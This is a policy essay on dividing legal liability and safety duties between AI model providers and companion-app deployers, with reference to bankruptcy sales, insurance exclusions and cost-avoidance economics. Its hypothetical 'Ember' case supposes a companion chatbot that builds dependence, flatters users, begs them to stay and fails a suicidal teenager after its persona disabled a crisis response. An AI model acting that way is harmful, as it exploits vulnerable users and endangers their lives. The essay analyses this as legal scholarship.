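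The new owner will still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale closes. Dividing liability at that date works well for car crashes, which happen on a known day, but less well for emotional dependence that began under one owner and became an illness under the next.

Small apps often change hands without a bankruptcy, as OpenCharacter did. A company that buys only another company's assets generally doesn't inherit its liabilities. California makes an exception for some buyers that continue the seller's product line, so a family there might be able to sue the new owner.

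#### What the attorneys general want

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale terms, mainly over privacy. The assets included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the records also contain the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The states objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman.

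Character Technologies has since said that Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That is good for the children's privacy, but injured children may need those records. A risk score could show that the company knew a particular child was in danger, and the chats are often the best evidence of what caused an illness. In its announcement, the company didn't explain what will happen to the records it keeps. The court could order the company to preserve them under seal and delete them after the deadline for bringing claims.

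*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the states have also asked the judge to keep models trained on sensitive data out of the sale. Jones points to two earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models, which were built with children's data in one case and biometric information from a photo app in the other. Excluding Character.AI's models would probably lower the sale price and leave less for creditors, some of whom may be injured users. Destroying them would also prevent the tests that could separate the model's fault from the persona's.

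### Will insurance pay?

An insurer usually still has to pay claims after its customer goes bankrupt, and courts often let an injured person pursue a bankrupt company to reach its insurance policy. For someone suing Character Technologies now, the size of its insurance could matter more than the auction price.

Standard insurance policies may not cover emotional harm. General liability policies cover bodily injury, which in many states doesn't include psychological injury without a physical one. Software companies' professional liability policies cover mistakes in their services but often exclude bodily injury. If a deployer had both, its general liability policy might not cover the harm to Ember's 15-year-old user, and its professional liability policy might not cover a suicide.

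Insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use or development of AI. Insurers don't have to use either exclusion, so a deployer's protection depends on its own policy. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, but a policy that covers a chatbot's wrong answers won't necessarily cover its failure to respond to a suicidal child.

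### Who should cover a deployer that can't pay?

A deployer with $100 in monthly revenue has little reason to fear a $10 million judgment, because he could pay only a tiny part of it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It reduces both his incentive to be careful and the family's chance of compensation.

Making the provider cover the shortfall would address both problems, since a provider that might have to pay for its customers would choose them more carefully. The objection is that this would be unfair to a provider that was only slightly at fault. In the earlier example, a provider found 5% at fault would pay $500,000 under separate shares, $2.4 million under Proposition 51 and the full $10 million under joint and several liability. Full liability is easier to defend when the model was defective, as in *Wimberly*, than when the provider was a little careless about a customer.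 Full liability would also do little about open-weight models, because their providers can't choose who downloads them.

Legislators could instead require companion apps to carry insurance, as they do for cars. Insurers would then have a financial reason to ask about age checks and crisis tests before an app launches. The law would have to specify what the insurance covers, because a policy that excludes AI or purely psychological injury would not pay for these harms. The policy could also be too small. If Ember's deployer had carried $1 million of cover, the family's total under Proposition 51 would rise from $4.4 million to at most $5.4 million, little more than half the award.

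An app with 400 users might not be able to afford even that much cover. A provider could make it cheaper by buying one policy for all its companion customers and adding the cost to their fees. The provider is well placed to do this because it can test each persona and measure how much each app uses the model. It could also let a developer experiment with a few adult testers and require proof of insurance before the app opens to the public. That would keep some hobbyists out of the market, but it seems reasonable to expect someone who sells emotional relationships to strangers to be able to pay for at least some of the harm.

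## How should safety duties be divided between provider and deployer?

Preventing an injury is better than compensating a family afterward, and prevention depends on each company knowing its duties. Writers on AI liability have suggested four main ways to divide those duties, though few of them had companion apps in mind.

The simplest division makes the deployer answer for its own product. Jack Solowey argued for this approach to financial firms at the Cato Institute in 2024. He thought a broker that broke securities law while using a general-purpose model could probably have prevented the violation more cheaply than the model's developer, partly because the broker has a compliance team. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's broader argument that "AI safety is not a model property" because context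 determines whether an output is harmful. A character who ignores somebody's despair may suit a novel but be terrible for a lonely child, and the deployer knows which product it is selling. But Seewa AI's lone developer has no compliance team. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small companies serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

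Others would hold the provider responsible because it can fix the model once for every app. According to the Transparency Coalition, a framework from the Center for Humane Technology would place liability largely on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than on the thousands of businesses that pay to use their models. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) adds that a developer's duties shouldn't end at release, since many risks appear only once people use the product. She relies partly on *DeVries*, the Supreme Court's ruling on asbestos parts on ships, but the reasoning she quotes gives her argument little support here. The Court thought that the maker of the whole product, which in Ember's case is the deployer, often knows the combined danger better than the maker of a part.

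The provider may also not know how to fix the model. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the chatbot failed to reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, even though OpenAI controlled both the model and the app.

Dividing duties by control and knowledge avoids blaming a company for something it couldn't change. *Law at the Speed of AI* ties liability to control of each layer. Brown would also give deployers a way to report problems to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them. But this division is hard to apply when the layers mix. Neumann and Singh compare some AI products to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. Dividing duties by knowledge also gives providers a reason not to examine their customers' apps.

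Under the last option, the provider has a minimum duty that it can't pass on by contract, and the deployer adds whatever else its product needs. Williams and colleagues come close to this. They expect that regulators will have to make providers reduce the risks of later modifications, for example by limiting what customers can change. They would also place duties on deployers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their main concerns include cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they don't say what the minimum should be for a companion app.

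### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study accidents often favor making the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost liable for it. For a crisis response, which party that is depends on how many apps share the model. Suppose fixing the response inside the model costs $1 million, while a separate filter costs each deployer $20,000. With 200 companion apps, the filters would cost $4 million in total, so the provider should fix the model. With ten apps, they would cost only $200,000, so the deployers should add the filters.

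*Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one central design change is often easier than getting every user to be careful all the time. It also argues that designing against malice is often wasteful, because a malicious person can adapt and could more easily just stop. On that view, a provider should design for careless personas but not for a developer who deliberately trains the crisis response away.

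The costs of preventing harm are rarely this clear in practice. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI. The developer could have trained a more cautious model, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it. Experts also disagree about who should be responsible in finance. Solowey favours the regulated firm, while Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks that the AI developer or adviser may well be the cheapest avoider of negligent financial advice.

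Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* for abandoning the test, because the person closest to the injury, such as a doctor using medical software, often looks like the cheapest avoider but can't control the system. Segal would instead place liability on whoever can best observe and govern the risk at scale. For a companion app, that could be either the provider, which controls the training, or the deployer, which can follow users for months.

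The test works worst when prevention needs both companies. To protect a teenager from dependence, for example, the deployer has to find out the user's age, and the provider has to supply a model that acts on it. Suppose the provider's part costs $200,000, the deployer's costs $100,000, and together they prevent $1 million of harm, but neither prevents any alone. Under the test, the duty would fall on the deployer, whose age check would be useless without the provider's part.

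Fixed shares of the damages can fail too. If the provider always pays 10%, it has no financial reason to spend $200,000 to prevent $1 million in harm, because it would save only $100,000. A negligence rule works better in theory. A careless company pays all the damages if the other company was careful, so both have a reason to be careful. In practice, this requires a court that can tell who was careful and a defendant that can pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work to argue more broadly that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in preventing it.

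### Can a rule for deployers alone make apps less safe?

The American companion-chatbot laws put the safety duty on the deployer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how such a rule could reduce safety.

In the simplest version of their model, a provider and a deployer first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then builds an AI model with safety level *s*, and the deployer raises that level to *t*. Revenue is proportional to *t*. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the provider's share of revenue is *d* and the other constants equal 1, the provider's profit is *dt* − *s*² and the deployer's is (1 − *d*)*t* − (*t* − *s*)². A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

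The table works through two of their examples for companies that split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety the provider supplies | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Suppose an app would reach a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If the deployer is required to reach at least 0.49, the provider stops investing and the deployer bears the whole cost. The provider knows that the deployer must meet the minimum however safe the model is. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum below the unregulated level always has this effect in the simple game, unless one company takes all the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety. Stronger rules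 for both companies can make both richer, because each can then count on the other to invest in safety.

These assumptions don't fit Ember well. In the game, the deployer can add safety but never remove it, while Ember's deployer disabled a safeguard. The game also assumes that safer products earn more, but a companion that flatters its users and begs them to stay might well earn more than a safer one. Finally, it assumes penalties strict enough that no company breaks the rules, which is hard to imagine in a market full of one-person apps.

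*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that, in a model with several competing deployers, a minimum safety requirement for deployers never backfires by making the provider invest less, though very strict rules could push the provider out of the market. Legislators therefore shouldn't treat backfiring as an established fact. The case for a provider duty doesn't depend on it, because the provider in the model may invest too little even when deployers behave well. Its safety work benefits every customer, but its fees recover only part of that benefit.

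### What should each company have to do?

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and types of harm need different liability rules. Duties vary just as much within a single app. The table assumes that the provider hosts the model.

| Duty | Who knows most? | Who can act? | Deployer answers | Provider answers | Duties follow control and knowledge | Provider keeps a minimum |
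|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Provider about the model, deployer about the user | Both | Deployer adds a filter or picks a safer model | Provider makes it work in every app | Provider handles replies, deployer handles referrals | Provider keeps it working under ordinary personas; deployer tests it |
| Age checks | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Provider demands them by contract | Deployer | Deployer checks; provider's model adapts to the age |
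| Limits on personas | Deployer about the character, provider about its effects | Both | Deployer | Provider | Deployer writes, provider tests common types | Provider blocks the most dangerous, deployer limits the rest |
| Features that build dependence | Deployer | Deployer, except for flattery learned in training | Deployer | Provider trains out flattery and bans the worst features | Deployer for features, provider for training | Deployer; provider tests for flattery |
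| Warnings to deployers | Provider | Provider | Only what the contract promises | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Warnings to users | Deployer, if it has the provider's test results | Deployer | Deployer | Provider writes, deployer displays | Deployer | Deployer |
| Monitoring | Provider about messages, deployer about months of use | Both | Deployer | Provider | Each watches what it can see | Provider screens for emergencies, deployer looks for patterns |
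| Incident reports | Deployer usually hears first | Both | Deployer | Provider | Each reports what it learns | Both, and each informs the other |
| Notice of model updates | Provider | Provider | Only what the contract promises | Provider | Provider | Provider tells deployers, who tell users |
| Cutting off a customer | Provider, if it investigates | Provider | Provider may | Provider must | Provider must, once it knows | Provider must, after a short deadline for repairs |

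Age checks are the easiest duty to assign, because nearly everyone would leave them to the company that runs the sign-up page, as the *Verge* factors do. Crisis response is harder to assign, partly because a crisis can develop slowly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that California's and New York's rules cover only expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and miss distress that emerges gradually and indirectly. The deployer has the months of chats that would reveal such distress, but may need the provider's model to detect it.

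Personas and dependence overlap. A model bill from the consumer group Public Citizen restricts chatbot features that claim feelings, simulate a relationship, or nudge the user to return for companionship. Ember's deployer could stop the nudges immediately. It could also rewrite the persona so the character no longer claims to be in love, but the language model may have learned to talk about its feelings in training, and then only the provider can address the cause.

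Among safety duties, warning users deserves the least weight. Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* compares AI disclosures to the website banners that people learn to ignore, and argues that an hourly reminder is unlikely to solve emotional over-reliance.

Advance notice of updates is an easier duty for the provider to meet. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites research that compares a companion's sudden change of behaviour to a breakup. Only the provider knows when it will change or retire a hosted model, and a few weeks' notice would let the deployer test its personas and prepare its users. Urgent safety fixes shouldn't have to wait that long.

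Incident reports are more controversial. Sharkey expects lawsuits to reveal information about risks, but Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing them. Both effects are plausible, and the second is worrying for companion apps because a provider that collects reports from hundreds of deployers is also collecting evidence against itself. Making the reports compulsory would help, since a provider could then be penalized for not investigating. Ramakrishnan goes further and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate properly.

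### How would Ember's family fare?

If only the deployer were liable in version A, where the persona disabled the crisis response, the provider would have little legal reason to build a sturdier one. Making only the provider liable would excuse a deployer who never tested a crisis conversation before launch. If liability were divided by control, the companies would spend the lawsuit arguing over whether the persona or the model had failed. If each company had a minimum duty, the family could show that both had fallen short without settling that argument, because the provider's crisis response failed under an ordinary persona and the deployer didn't test it.

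Version B differs because the provider retrained the model on its own machines. It would be sensible to require the provider, at a minimum, to repeat its crisis tests before releasing the retrained model. The deployer would still have to choose its sample conversations carefully, but it might be unable to run the provider's tests itself.

The argument that the provider can fix the model once for everybody is weakest in version C, because once the provider released the files, only the deployer could repair Ember's copy. Three of the four approaches put most of the responsibility on the deployer here, and the fourth would give the provider a duty it mostly can't perform.

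In version D, the provider's engineers saw the persona and helped integrate it, so it would be odd to hold the deployer solely responsible. The companies' contract might still assign all responsibility to the deployer, which is a good reason for a duty that contracts can't shift.

A minimum duty seems to work best across the four versions, provided it stays small. The provider of a hosted model could be required to make sure its crisis response still works under ordinary personas, give deployers honest test results, notify them of updates, and act on serious complaints. The harder drafting problem is defining "ordinary". Regulators could publish some test personas and keep others secret, so that providers can't train their models merely to pass the tests.

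### Would providers close their models to outside builders?

Some model providers might stop serving companion apps if they were given safety duties. Williams and colleagues warn that such duties could make providers overly restrictive, and DuPont stopped selling implant materials even while it was winning its lawsuits. *Mapping AI Policy* adds that where new firms can enter the market easily, rules that bind only established firms may send business to less scrupulous suppliers.

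Providers are much more likely to restrict access if they face unlimited liability for every customer's product than if they have a short list of duties they can budget for. Anthropic's rules for Claude already prevent deployers from blocking emergency information, and the company still sells access to outside developers. Some hobbyists would probably lose access to the best models or pay more for them, which is a real loss but a smaller one than the objection suggests.

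### Does monitoring invade private conversations?

This objection is stronger for companion apps than for most software because people tell companions things they would never tell a friend. The users Eom and colleagues interviewed described safety mechanisms that stigmatised the people they were meant to protect, and many had become resigned to their lack of privacy. A filter that treats every sad message as an emergency could drive users away from the only place some of them talk about their problems.

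But much of the minimum duty involves no surveillance of users. A model can respond to a suicidal message without anyone reading or storing it. The provider can also test a persona on simulated users and check the deployer's system instructions, which are business text rather than users' private messages.

Noticing a user's decline over several months requires a record of their past chats. The deployer usually keeps one already, so it should watch for these declines, without copying the chats to the provider. An automated system could first offer help in the conversation and involve a human reviewer only when someone seems to be in serious danger. Some people will still miss out on help because no one was reviewing their chats. Legislators who value private conversation should acknowledge this and not demand perfect detection.

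### What can an open-weight provider do?

An open-weight provider can't supervise anyone, so no sensible rule would require it to. *Mapping AI Policy* also argues that it may be unfair to blame an open model's creators for one application's failure if developers have built the model into hundreds of applications.

That argument limits the duty without removing it. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares a special exemption for open models to charities' old immunity in tort law, a theory he calls discredited. Someone who gives something away still has to take reasonable care. An open-weight provider can do so before release by testing how the model responds to users in crisis, retraining a copy on a few thousand affectionate conversations to see what happens, and publishing the results alongside the model files. A third company that hosts the model for app developers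 could take on the duties of screening messages and cutting off customers.

If someone deliberately removes a sound safeguard, the provider has no practical way to stop them, so responsibility should lie with whoever removed it.
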